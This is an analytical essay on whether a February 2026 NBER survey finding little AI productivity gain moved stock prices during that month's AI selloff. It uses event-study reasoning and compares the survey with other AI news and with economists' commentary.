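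The Decoder reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had lost a total of $950 billion by about 6 February, ten days before the date on the working paper. If Asia Financial's trillion-dollar figure refers to the same companies, they had lost nearly all of it by then.

### Which fear moved which companies

The timing of a stock's fall is a rough guide to which of the two fears caused it. The returns fear should lower a company's stock when it announces its own spending, while the disruption fear should lower it when another company announces a product, even if the first company's results are good.

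By that test, the hyperscalers suffered mostly from fears about returns. Microsoft had its worst day immediately after its results, and Amazon's bad week followed its spending forecast. Companies that receive this spending often rose on the same sort of news. Nvidia gained almost 2% in late trading after Alphabet announced its plan. Equinix, which owns data centres, rose 10.4% on 12 February after forecasting a strong year, although its latest results had disappointed. These shares should have fallen too if investors had doubted that the spending would happen. Investors seem instead to have doubted that the companies paying for the data centres would get their money back.

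Software and information companies show the opposite pattern. LegalZoom and RELX fell because of Anthropic's product, and AppLovin fell despite its profit. J.P. Morgan's analysts attributed the software losses largely to concern about disruption from new language models.

Some losses pass neither test. Microsoft fell with the software companies on 3 February, when it had announced nothing new, and AMD, Cisco and Apple all had their own problems. Much of the selling also led to more selling. J.P. Morgan mentioned "aggressive de-risking", and Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Ford and Reinicke that falling prices create momentum that leads other people to sell. Bitcoin dropped to $72,000 in the same week, its lowest since November 2024, according to The Jakarta Post. Neither fear explains that drop very well, since Bitcoin is not a business that sells software or builds AI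 data centres.

The two fears could also reinforce each other through the loan market. Over the four weeks to early February, more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies fell to distressed prices, at which lenders doubt they will be fully repaid. UBS strategists quoted by Choe expected more defaults among weaker borrowers as they lost business to AI. That could raise borrowing costs for everyone, including the hyperscalers, which were borrowing heavily to build data centres. The strategists thought that, in a less likely but more damaging scenario, it could undercut the AI boom.

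Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank had a simpler explanation for why the companies building AI and those it might replace fell in the same fortnight. He told clients that as recently as October, investors had priced almost every technology company as a winner from AI. They then began to look for losers and found them in both groups. Reid thought the selling in older industries had gone too far, and that there would still be too little evidence at the end of 2026 to identify the winners and losers with confidence.

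### The survey in the market reports

None of the detailed market reports from before 16 February mentions the survey. These are the reports on the software rout by Ford and Reinicke, Varghese, Free Malaysia Today and The Jakarta Post on 5 February, and later reports by Edwards (10 February), Dogra (11 February), Choe (13 February) and Wittenstein and Vlastelica (15 February). Between them, they attribute the falls to company results, spending forecasts, new AI tools, a broker's downgrade, memory prices, high valuations and the momentum of the selling. Pringle's article of 16 February, the day the working paper was published, does not mention the survey either.

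Choe's report on the 12 February fall came closest to the survey's subject. He wrote that people were increasingly asking whether businesses spending heavily on AI would see enough profit and productivity to justify it. So investors were already worrying about the survey's question before they had its results. A reader who saw the survey a few days later could easily have mistaken it for the source of that doubt.

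American stock markets were closed on Monday 16 February for a public holiday and reopened on Tuesday. Fortune published its article on the survey at 1:32 that afternoon, New York time. Selling returned in late February, and the Kent Clark Center named Citrini's imagined scenario as one catalyst. In *Follow the money*, a commentary written before Nvidia reported its results, the bank BNY described significant volatility in shares around the world during February and expected those results to settle the argument about returns on AI.

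BNY also reported that the ten-year yield had fallen from 4.31% to 4.01% in two weeks. It linked much of the fall to Kevin Warsh, the nominee to lead the US central bank, who had called AI the "most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" and expected it to hold down prices. If BNY was right, bond investors in February expected AI to raise productivity a great deal, while nine in ten executives in the survey had not yet seen that happen.

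## Whether the survey could have moved prices

The NBER dated the survey 16 February, a market holiday, so American investors could not trade on it until the next day, when the selloff was already over. Unless the results got out earlier, the survey played no part in the trillion-dollar loss.

### What investors could have seen earlier

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, issued the paper in its own series, dated only "February 2026", so it may have posted the paper some days before the NBER did. It is unlikely to have done so before February, because Yotzov and colleagues were still collecting German and British answers in January. The paper therefore almost certainly came out too late to have affected Microsoft's worst day, 29 January.

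If Hoover posted the paper in the first days of February, it could have added to the selling between 3 and 13 February. For that to happen, enough investors would have had to find it and sell because of it, without the journalists covering the selloff hearing about it. That isn't impossible, but there is no sign that it happened.

One result from the survey did come out early. On 5 February the Bank of England reported that firms in its panel expected AI to raise their productivity by around 0.6% a year over the next three years. That adds up to about 1.8%, close to the 1.86% that Yotzov and colleagues give for Britain, so the figure probably came from the same answers. The Bank didn't report what effect on productivity firms had seen over the past three years. A week later the economist Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, said that expecting 0.6% "is really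 a lot". Robinson reported the remark in *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*, under the heading "Firms optimistic". So the part of the survey that investors could read during the selloff was encouraging.

The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, came closer to the discouraging part of the survey on 5 February, when he said in answer to a question that there would be a lag between firms adopting AI and any effect on productivity. Traders heard this within minutes or hours from Newsquawk, a news service for professionals, in an item titled *BoE Governor Bailey (Q&A), asked about AI adoption's impact on productivity* (2026). But Newsquawk filed the item under fixed income (bonds), and it contained no survey results. Software shares were already in their seventh straight day of losses.

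Executives had also answered survey questions about AI before. The Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook for 2026*, published on 17 December 2025, reported that more than half of the firms in a survey of finance chiefs had spent money on AI in the previous 12 months.

If the NBER's date is right, the survey caused none of the February selloff. If Hoover released it earlier, it could have caused some of the later losses, but not Microsoft's fall on 29 January. In either case, it could have affected prices from 17 February onwards, and economists have a standard way to test for that.

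### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's actual return, the percentage change in its price, with the return one would have expected without the news.

The researcher begins by choosing the event date, the first day investors could trade on the news. For the survey, this is 17 February. Many researchers also look at the day before, in case the news leaked, and the day after, in case investors were slow to react. They write this three-day window as (−1, +1).

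The researcher then needs to know how the share normally behaves. This comes from an estimation window, a long run of trading days before the event, often between 100 and 250 of them. A regression over those days gives two numbers, *a* and *b*, for the formula

expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *a* is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and is usually close to zero. *b* measures how strongly the share follows the market. A share with a *b* of 1.2 tends to rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%.

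The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. A share with a *b* of 1.2 that falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1% has an abnormal return of about −1.8%, because the market's fall accounts for the other 1.2 percentage points.

Shares have abnormal returns every day, mostly for reasons nobody can identify, so the last step is to test whether this one was unusually large. The researcher divides it by the standard deviation of the share's abnormal returns in the estimation window, a measure of their typical size. Researchers conventionally call the return significant if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because a move that large would occur by chance on only about one day in 20.

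The estimation window is hard to choose. If it includes the selloff, the typical abnormal return looks large and the test will miss modest effects. If it ends before 28 January, the test compares a volatile February with a calmer period and may treat a fall that was ordinary for that month as significant. Even a significant result shows only that something unusual happened to the share that day, not which news caused it.

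### The hyperscalers on 17 February

The S&P 500 closed 0.1% higher at 6,843.22 on February 17, after being up 0.5% and down almost 1% during the day, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/17/2026* (2026).

The table below uses real share prices from the *US Stock Market Closing Report* for 13 February and Briefing.com's *After Hours Report* (2026) for 17 February, except that Microsoft's second price comes from The Motley Fool Australia's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Share Price and News* (2026). The expected return is illustrative and assumes that *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2 for each company. Alphabet's prices are for its class C shares.

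| | Close, 13 Feb | Close, 17 Feb | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $401.32 | $396.86 | −1.11% | +0.12% | −1.23% |
| Alphabet | $306.02 | $302.82 | −1.05% | +0.12% | −1.17% |
| Amazon | $198.79 | $201.15 | +1.19% | +0.12% | +1.07% |
| Average of the three | | | −0.32% | +0.12% | −0.44% |

The market hardly moved, so the assumed *b* has little effect on the expected return, which would be 0.08% with a *b* of 0.8 and 0.16% with a *b* of 1.6.

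The standard deviation matters much more. If we assume, again for illustration, that each share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the test statistics are −0.8 for Microsoft, −0.8 for Alphabet and +0.7 for Amazon. All three are well below 1.96 in absolute value. Recent trading also suggests these were ordinary moves. Alphabet's other main class of shares had fallen 1.06% on Friday 13 February, when the S&P 500 was almost unchanged. On 10 February, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), Alphabet had fallen 1.78% while the index lost 0.3%.

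On 17 February, a large software fund fell 2.2%, while Nvidia rose 1.2% and the chipmaker Broadcom rose 2.3%. Amazon had its first gain since 2 February. The survey should have had the opposite effect, lowering the share prices of AI suppliers and helping those of software firms recover.

The timing of price moves within the day doesn't fit the survey as a cause well either. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell as much as 1% in the morning, recovered steadily to be up as much as 1.1% in the afternoon, and closed 0.5% higher. Fortune published Rogelberg's article on the survey at 1:32 p.m., after the morning fall. Professional investors might have read the paper itself over the holiday and sold at the opening, but it is hard to see why they would have bought the shares back within hours.

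Briefing.com's report for the day lists more than 100 items of company and general news, but not the survey. Some of those items could have affected the hyperscalers, including a CNBC report that the White House was considering making data-centre builders absorb utility costs, which would reduce the return on AI spending. Even if Microsoft and Alphabet had fallen far enough to pass the test, the CNBC report would have explained the fall at least as well as the survey.

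A longer window makes little difference. On 18 February the software fund rose 1.3%, Microsoft 0.7% and Amazon 1.8%, according to the next day's *After Hours Report*, which mentioned bargain-hunting after the long weakness in software. The S&P 500 rose 0.6%, or 38.09 points according to Associated Press. Over the two days, Microsoft lost 0.4% and Amazon gained 3%. Rogelberg's article was still Fortune's most popular story on 19 February, so the survey was attracting many readers while these shares, on the whole, recovered.

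### How large an effect the test could detect

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the survey had no effect. These companies are so large that even a small percentage of their market value is a great deal of money.

Microsoft was worth about $2.98 trillion on 13 February. With a standard deviation of 1.5%, its abnormal return would have to reach 1.96 × 1.5%, or 2.94%, to count as significant, which is about $88 billion in a single day. Its actual abnormal return was −1.23%, or about $37 billion, which is too small for the test to show whether the survey caused all of it or none of it.

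Averaging several companies helps, because some of their random movements cancel out. If the hyperscalers' abnormal returns were unrelated to one another, averaging three of them would cut the standard deviation from 1.5% to about 0.87%. But investors tend to buy and sell these shares together. With an assumed correlation of 0.4 between each pair, the standard deviation of the average is

1.5% × √((1 + 2 × 0.4) ÷ 3) ≈ 1.16%

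The average would then have to move by about 2.3% to be statistically significant, or roughly $205 billion if the three companies were equal in size and worth $9 trillion together. A true effect of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time, since random movements would push the measured figure below the threshold as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the effect would have to be about 2.8 standard deviations, or roughly $290 billion.

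On these assumptions, the 95% confidence range for the three companies' abnormal return on 17 February runs from a loss of about $245 billion to a gain of about $165 billion. The test therefore cannot rule out an effect of $50 billion or even $100 billion, but it can rule out a loss on the scale that Asia Financial reported. A trillion dollars is 11% of $9 trillion, which is more than nine standard deviations. If each share's standard deviation were 2% instead of 1.5%, the range would be a third wider but would still fall far short of a trillion-dollar loss.

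### The MIT report of August 2025

The MIT report *The GenAI Divide* is more likely than the survey to have moved share prices, because it was in the news by 19 August 2025, the day Nvidia and Palantir fell. According to the Law Gazette, the MIT researchers found that most organisations were trying out generative AI, and blamed the lack of returns on tools that did not learn from experience and fitted badly into existing ways of working. They also found that many employees were quietly using their own ChatGPT accounts, with small benefits that were hard to measure.

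The timing fits, since investors could read about the survey before they sold. The shares that fell were also in companies selling AI chips and software, as one would expect after bad news about returns on AI. But Altman's warning about a bubble was circulating at about the same time and gave investors a reason to sell the same shares. An event study can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together and would move prices in the same direction.

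Nvidia's 3.5% fall on 19 August 2025 was not extraordinary for the company either. It lost 2.2% on 13 February 2026, a day when the S&P 500 hardly moved. Nvidia was worth a little over $4 trillion in August 2025, so the fall that day was about $150 billion. Reaching the trillion dollars that the Law Gazette mentioned would mean adding the losses of many other companies, probably over several days, and attributing them all to one report. The MIT report probably contributed to a bad day for AI shares, but the trillion-dollar claim is much weaker.

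The episode also makes it less likely that the NBER survey moved prices six months later. Share prices respond to the difference between news and what investors expected. By February 2026, investors already knew of a report that 95% of AI projects earned nothing. Those who believed it would have learned little from the survey's finding that about nine in ten firms saw no effect on productivity. They might even have been encouraged that executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

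### The Citrini scenario of February 2026

Citrini's scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James van Geelen and Alap Shah, was circulating widely by Monday 23 February and drew millions of views. It describes an economy in which AI agents replace so many office workers that output keeps growing while consumers can no longer afford to buy it. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. Software companies default on their loans, and travel booking sites, financial advisers and tax preparers lose their business. Van Geelen and Shah said it was not a forecast.

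Shares in IBM fell 13% on 23 February. The Economist, as quoted by the Kent Clark Center, attributed the fall to "vague worries" about what AI meant for the company. With a standard deviation of 2%, an unexplained fall of that size would be more than six standard deviations, so an event study would easily detect it. Identifying the cause is harder. The Kent Clark Center thought that both Citrini and new AI tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had helped to prompt the fear.

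*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an event study of the same week, examined 31 companies around what it calls a "market-validation event" on 24 February: eight vendors that service older computer systems, 16 financial companies that rely heavily on such systems, and seven software or infrastructure firms for comparison. Trading volume was about twice normal among the vendors and the comparison firms, and about 45% above normal among the financial companies. Only some of this attention led to large price falls, which suggests that investors were distinguishing between kinds of business. But the main window ran from the day before the event to the day after, so it included 23 February, when investors were reading Citrini and selling IBM. The results can't show how much of the reaction was to the event and how much was to the previous day's news.

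Still, this is the strongest of the three cases. The scenario reached a very large audience just as the selling began, and it described harm to the kinds of company whose shares fell. It also shows that a document can affect prices without new data, since Van Geelen and Shah had surveyed nobody. Many experts doubted their conclusions. The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the valuations of firms with many white-collar staff. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Anil Kashyap, a panel member, objected that the scenario has large organisations responding "way, way more quickly than is plausible".

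The survey could therefore have affected prices even though it contained little that was new to investors. But it reported averages for thousands of anonymous firms, so it didn't give investors the kind of vivid reason to sell particular companies that Citrini gave them.

### How shares respond to other AI news

Company announcements are a useful comparison because investors know exactly which firm is involved. Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues studied hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. When companies announced layoffs because of AI, the average share-price return was close to zero (Ma 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*). The reaction was negative or close to zero for more than half of the announcements, though shares in some firms, such as the payments company Block, jumped. In earlier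 work, the researchers found that announcing an investment in AI did not consistently raise a company's share price either.

Ma thinks the weak reaction reflects hidden costs. In the team's analysis of millions of employee reviews, sentiment about AI dropped sharply after such layoffs, and firms where employees disliked AI tended to be less productive. Alternatively, investors may have already expected the layoffs or taken them as a sign of weak sales, or large gains and losses could have cancelled out in the average. The study also covers companies that use AI, whereas some of the February losses were at companies that sell it. Even so, if a company's own decision to replace staff with AI has no consistent effect on its share price, there is little reason to expect a large effect from a survey that identifies no companies.

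Product launches have had clearer effects. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by Eisfeldt and co-authors that firms whose workforces were more exposed to AI gained 5% in value in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looked at 29 later releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and 36 from smaller providers. Firms whose shares had most closely followed a measure of AI consumption over the 13 weeks before a major release did better in the days around it than firms whose shares had followed the measure least closely.

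Averaging over many events makes such a test far more sensitive. If the random error on a single day is 1.16%, the error in an average of 29 separate events is 1.16% ÷ √29, or about 0.22%. An average effect of 0.42% would then be statistically significant, while a single event would need an effect of about 2.3%. For companies worth $9 trillion, the smallest detectable effect falls from about $205 billion to under $40 billion. The survey came out only once, so researchers cannot get this precision for it.

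Researchers can try to adjust for other news. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) measured cumulative returns from 15 days before AI models came out, to capture the effect of leaks. In its tests on government bond yields, it also adjusted for surprises in economic data, the general tone of the news and the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect shares to be. The same adjustments would help in studying 17 and 18 February, but they could not remove the effect of news specific to one industry, such as the White House's plans for data centres.

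Repeated bad news about AI could also affect share prices without causing an obvious fall on any one day. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tests whether investors demand a higher return on shares that are sensitive to such news, using measures of AI risk built from Wall Street Journal articles published between 2016 and 2025. A similar effect from the survey would be a lasting change in what investors were willing to pay for AI shares. The paper's data end a month before the selloff, so they can't establish what happened in February.

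### The case for a smaller role

If the survey moved prices, it most likely did so by strengthening a worry investors already had. It had a large sample, came from respected institutions and produced an easily remembered number. A fund manager who already doubted the hyperscalers might have used it to persuade colleagues not to buy after the fall. That would have slowed the recovery in share prices without causing a fall on the day the survey came out.

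Some investors also had large gains to protect. Meta's shares had risen nearly 450% between the end of 2022 and the start of 2026, and Alphabet's more than 250%, according to Fortune (2026). After such a rise, even a modest doubt about future profits could be a reason to sell.

The survey could plausibly have moved prices, but this is almost impossible to test with share prices alone. If it reduced the hyperscalers' returns by 0.1 percentage points a day for ten trading days, the loss on $9 trillion would be about $90 billion. But the standard deviation of random movements over ten days would be about 3.7%, so only an effect above 7%, or roughly $650 billion, would be statistically significant.

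Other evidence could show more directly whether the survey moved prices. The most convincing would be brokers' notes or fund managers' letters from late February that cite the survey as a reason for cutting a profit forecast or selling shares. Trading records would also help if they showed that funds whose managers had read the paper sold more than similar funds whose managers had not. So would minute-by-minute prices, if they showed AI shares falling each time a major news service reported the results and there was no other news. If the survey contributed to the fall, Microsoft, which sells AI services to businesses, should also have fallen more than Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising and can profit from AI even if other firms do not.

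The March rewording of the survey's abstract offers another possible test. The data had not changed, so investors who reread the figures would have had no reason to trade. If AI shares fell when news outlets reported the new wording, and nothing else explained the fall, the headline itself would have moved prices.

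## How investors and economists read the survey

Within a day of the survey's release, journalists were using it in arguments about whether AI would be profitable. But many of the remarks they cited alongside it came from people discussing AI in general who never mentioned the survey.

After giving the results, Rogelberg quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." The line comes from Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, which does not mention the survey. In *AI is everywhere except in the data*, the Fortune journalist Jason Ma (2026) dated Slok's note to 14 February, two days before the NBER issued the paper. Slok's notes on AI from June, July and August don't mention the survey either. His similar conclusion, based on other evidence, supports the survey's findings but doesn't show how anyone on Wall Street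 reacted to them.

The investors Wittenstein and Vlastelica quoted on 15 February, including Julia Wang of Nomura, also spoke before the NBER issued the paper. Most of the people who discussed the survey in print were economists, policy analysts and journalists.

### What the headlines left out

According to the headline on Rogelberg's article, thousands of chief executives had "just admitted" that AI had no impact on employment or productivity. "Admitted" suggests a confession, but the executives had answered a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of higher productivity and output appeared only in the body of the article. People Matters likewise put only the findings on past effects in its headline.

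ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains* called the result "damning", but it mentioned, just below the headline, "continued hopes" of higher productivity. DigiconAsia's *OECD and NBER research point to caveats about AI productivity overpromises* (2026) was unusual in putting the executives' "modest output expectations" in its summary line.

After reporting the survey results, ITPro quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The article therefore gave readers a reason to doubt AI spending and a reason to fear for office work, but only the first came from the survey.

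### A warning about AI valuations

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, used the survey to argue against AI shares. His working paper of 17 April, *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026), opens with five facts for readers to keep in mind, the first of which is that around 80% of the surveyed firms reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity.

Storm argues that AI speeds up some tasks but creates others, because people have to supervise the tools, correct their errors and repair their weak code. He expects the net productivity gain to be small, to fade quickly and to fall far short of justifying the capital spending. He also thinks the boom is already in trouble, with AI firms running short of cash and starting a price war.

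He wrongly describes all 6,000 firms in the survey as active users of generative AI, though 31% used none of the listed technologies and only 41% generated text with AI. This barely weakens his argument, because at least 84% of the firms that did use AI reported no effect on productivity. He also cites the cautious figure of 80% from the first abstract, although the revised abstract already gave "nine-in-ten".

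Leaving out the forecasts is more serious. Storm accepts the executives' judgement about the past, but the same executives expected a productivity gain five times as large over the next three years. It is reasonable to trust executives more about the past than about the future, but readers need to know both answers to decide whether to do so.

Some of Storm's evidence about what AI can do is also already out of date. He cites the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on real freelance projects. The best model had succeeded on 2.5% of the work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 41.3%. Better models don't guarantee higher productivity in ordinary firms, but Storm's argument now depends more on the obstacles inside those firms than on the weakness of the technology.

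Slok was slower to warn about valuations, and in the first months of the year he mostly argued against the fear of AI disruption. On 9 February, during the software rout, he was optimistic about the American economy, and his reasons included the return of manufacturing and expansionary government budgets (Fortune, 2026). In his note of 14 February, he concluded that AI would probably help workers in some sectors instead of replacing them in all, and he gave no warning about share prices. In Apollo's *Fed Pricing Reveals Market Expectations About the AI Adoption Pace*, written while software shares were under pressure, he was struck that the talk in markets had turned to mass unemployment although the economic data had not changed.

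Slok published one chart in February that bears on returns. Apollo's *Investors do not believe AI will result in higher earnings* (2026), dated 10 February, tracks forecasts of 2026 earnings per share for the "Magnificent 7" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) and for the rest of the S&P 500, which Slok calls the S&P 493. If the chart's title is right, investors already expected no gains from AI outside technology six days before the NBER issued the survey, so the results should not have shocked them. But the forecasts cover only 2026, so they would not show whether investors expected AI to raise profits from 2028.

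On 30 June, Slok (2026) explicitly warned in *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector* that the value of AI companies depends entirely on profit margins eventually rising in the S&P 493. If those firms see no return, they will cut their AI spending, and AI suppliers will miss the earnings built into their share prices. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*, margins at the Magnificent 7 rose from around 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while those at the other companies stayed at about 10%.

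By 24 October Slok was blunter, writing that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that Slok's evidence included flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker across the S&P 493. This measure is close to the survey's sales per employee, but it comes from company accounts and covers some of the largest firms in America, while the typical firm in the survey has about 250 employees. Because two such different methods gave the same result, it is unlikely that the executives simply failed to notice a large effect.

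Slok's figures and the survey can both miss productivity gains that competition passes on to customers through lower prices. Suppose every accountancy firm uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time, and competition then forces them all to halve their fees. Each worker completes twice as many returns, but revenue per worker and profit margins may not change.

Two days after Slok's October note, Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, gave the opposite forecast, that AI investment would "ultimately pay off in terms of higher productivity and economywide profits". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson already saw gains in American productivity figures in February, and Imas came round to a similar view in March in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*.

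### An ordinary delay

Rogelberg's article compared the survey with what economists call the Solow paradox. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had spent heavily on computers, yet productivity growth had dropped from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards.

Productivity growth later rose by 1.5% between 1995 and 2005, according to Rogelberg, who presumably means percentage points a year. Over ten years, an increase of that size would leave output per worker about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. The American executives' forecast of 2.25% over three years is about 0.75 points a year, half the increase during the computer boom.

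Economists often explain such delays with a J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology must first retrain people and reorganise its work, which costs money and may lower productivity for a while. The gains come later, so a graph of productivity over time dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

In *The Impact of AI on Productivity* (Bloom, 2026), a talk at the San Francisco Fed on 24 March, Bloom illustrated this with the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to the machines. Owners built these factories tall and thin to suit the belts. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept everything else, and gained little. The benefit came 20 or 30 years later, from low, spread-out factories with a small motor at each machine.

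Bloom gives an example from his own work, selecting doctoral students at Stanford. The committee reads about 700 applications, with thousands of letters and transcripts in many languages, and he thinks AI would be ideal for the job. Stanford does not allow it because it fears the newspaper stories that might result. He expects obstacles like this to matter more than the quality of the technology over the next two or three years.

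One weakness of the comparison with computers and electricity is that people remember those technologies because they eventually raised productivity. Bloom pointed out that mobile phones and cloud computing, among others, did not reverse the long decline in productivity growth. Slok wrote in February that AI might follow a J-curve, but added, "Maybe not." The survey's finding of no effect can't settle the question, because a survey taken near the bottom of a J-curve would look much like a survey of a technology that never raises productivity.

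In his June note, Slok feared a "painful repricing" of AI shares if the gains took five years to arrive when investors expected them in five months. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, a steady stream of extra profit that begins in five years is worth about 35% less today than one that begins in five months, even if the annual profits are the same. Someone can therefore believe that AI will transform the economy and that AI shares are much too expensive.

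Slok also expected AI to differ from the computers of the 1980s in who would profit. In the textbook account, an innovator can charge high prices until rivals copy the product, and he thought computer companies had charged such prices. But the developers of language models began competing fiercely almost at once, which was driving the price for users towards zero. The value would then come from how other businesses used AI. In June he added that prices near zero would leave too little revenue for all the hyperscalers, even if demand for computing surged.

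So far, however, the AI boom has appeared only in the sellers' profit margins, as Slok (2026) found on 9 August in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*. This is consistent with his point about competition, since prices may still be falling towards the level he predicted. But in mid-2026, a future in which AI is cheap and customers get most of the benefit was still a forecast.

### Mildly good news

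Bloom gave the executives' forecasts more weight than most commentators did, and described the American forecast as "absolutely enormous". He told the San Francisco audience that he had been somewhat pessimistic about technology, but that the survey had made him more optimistic. He gave even odds that AI would end the long decline in productivity growth.

Whether it looks enormous depends on what one expected, because predictions about AI differ widely. The table converts several of these predictions into percentage points of growth a year.

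| Estimate | Effect on annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, for the next ten years | 0.05 points |
| US Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Surveyed executives, past three years | 0.1 points |
| Surveyed executives, next three years | 0.5 points |
| American executives only, next three years | 0.75 points |

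The comparison is rough because the Congressional Budget Office and Penn Wharton figures are for total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labour. The executives' forecast would have seemed surprisingly high to an investor who agreed with those two bodies, but very disappointing to one who believed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has projected economic growth of 10% to 20% a year.

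Some accounts overstated the good news. According to a written summary of a talk Bloom gave on 19 February, executives expect AI to double productivity growth. The calculation uses only the American answers, and even those imply a smaller increase. Adding 0.75 percentage points to annual growth of 1% to 1.5% would raise the growth rate by 50% to 75%.

The forecasts could also all be wrong in the same direction. Random errors largely cancel out across thousands of answers, but Bloom acknowledged that executives might all be too optimistic. He said he did not consider the data "hugely reliable", but he had struggled to think of a better source.

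American workers were much less hopeful about productivity than their executives, and Bloom offered two explanations. Workers may know better what AI can do because they handle the daily tasks, while executives hear about it from their boards and the press. He leaned towards the other explanation, that workers may think only about how AI could help with their present job, while executives ask whether the company needs a marketing department at all.

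*Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, found the number of firms using AI more surprising than the lack of results. The institute had expected AI to have little effect on employment because few firms would be using it, but most firms were using it and the effect was still small.

The optimists can't count on wider adoption for much of the forecast productivity gain, because executives expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%. If the new users gained as much as the existing ones, they would contribute about 0.1 of the 1.44 percentage points forecast. Nearly all of the gain would have to come from firms that already use AI and have mostly seen no benefit from it. Those firms could achieve it by reorganising their work, as the factory owners did, but not just by buying more software.

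### The "big bet"

Bloom's talk on 19 February was part of Markus' Academy, an online series run by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier. The slides headed "The Big Bet on AI Productivity" have Bloom's name on the title page, but Brunnermeier probably made them. Markus' Academy's *Nick Bloom on The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026) lists an introduction by Brunnermeier, and Bloom's first topic starts almost nine minutes into the recording. The slides contain none of the survey's results, and the written summary of Bloom's talk does not mention a bet. It therefore seems that Brunnermeier linked the survey to $650 billion of investment, rather than Bloom, the survey's co-author.

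According to the slides, AI companies, investors and the US government are all betting on AI. The companies are spending on data centres and sometimes on one another. In one example, Nvidia invests $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends $100 billion on Nvidia's chips, which raises Nvidia's profits and OpenAI's valuation. Investors have bet by buying shares in the Magnificent 7 and making private loans to data centres. The government is exposed through its debt, which the slides describe as sustainable only if productivity rises sharply.

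The government, the hyperscalers and their shareholders all need AI to raise productivity. The government can tax the resulting incomes and profits wherever in the economy they appear, but the hyperscalers and their shareholders need customers to pay them for AI. If Slok is right that competition will make AI very cheap, the government could collect the extra tax it is counting on while the shareholders lose money.

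The survey cannot show whether the bet on AI is right. According to one slide, a future in which AI speeds up its own development would for many years be hard to tell from one in which bottlenecks hold growth back. Small gains in the first three years are compatible with either.

### Can both fears be true?

The returns depend on what suppliers can charge as well as on how well AI works, so the two fears could both be true, contrary to Wang's remark.

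| | Disruption fear | Returns fear |
|---|---|---|
| AI works well and suppliers can charge for it | Justified | Not justified |
| AI works well but competition keeps it cheap | Justified | Justified |
| AI does little for most firms | Not justified | Justified |

An investor who takes the cheap-AI case seriously can reasonably hold both fears, but the survey can't strengthen both. Suppose this investor gives the first case in the table a 40% chance and the other two 30% each. The disruption fear then has a 70% chance of being right, and the returns fear 60%. If the investor judges the survey's results twice as likely in the third case, where AI does little for most firms, as in either of the others, the chances become about 31%, 23% and 46%. The returns fear's chance of being right rises from 60% to 69%, and the disruption fear's falls from 70% to 54%.

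The starting numbers are invented, but with any starting numbers, evidence that makes the last case more likely, without favouring either of the other two, will strengthen one fear and weaken the other. The finding of no effect therefore can't explain why software shares fell too.

The executives' forecasts might resolve this, but the job cuts they expected were small. Many software companies charge per user, so they would lose revenue if their customers employed fewer people. In an August note on AI disruption, Slok (2026) listed this among the ways AI could hurt such businesses. A software investor might therefore have sold because executives expected job cuts, while an investor in the hyperscalers sold because of the poor results so far. But the American executives forecast a cut of only 1.2% over three years. Losing that share of its users would barely affect a software company, and some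 software shares fell by 10% or more in a day.

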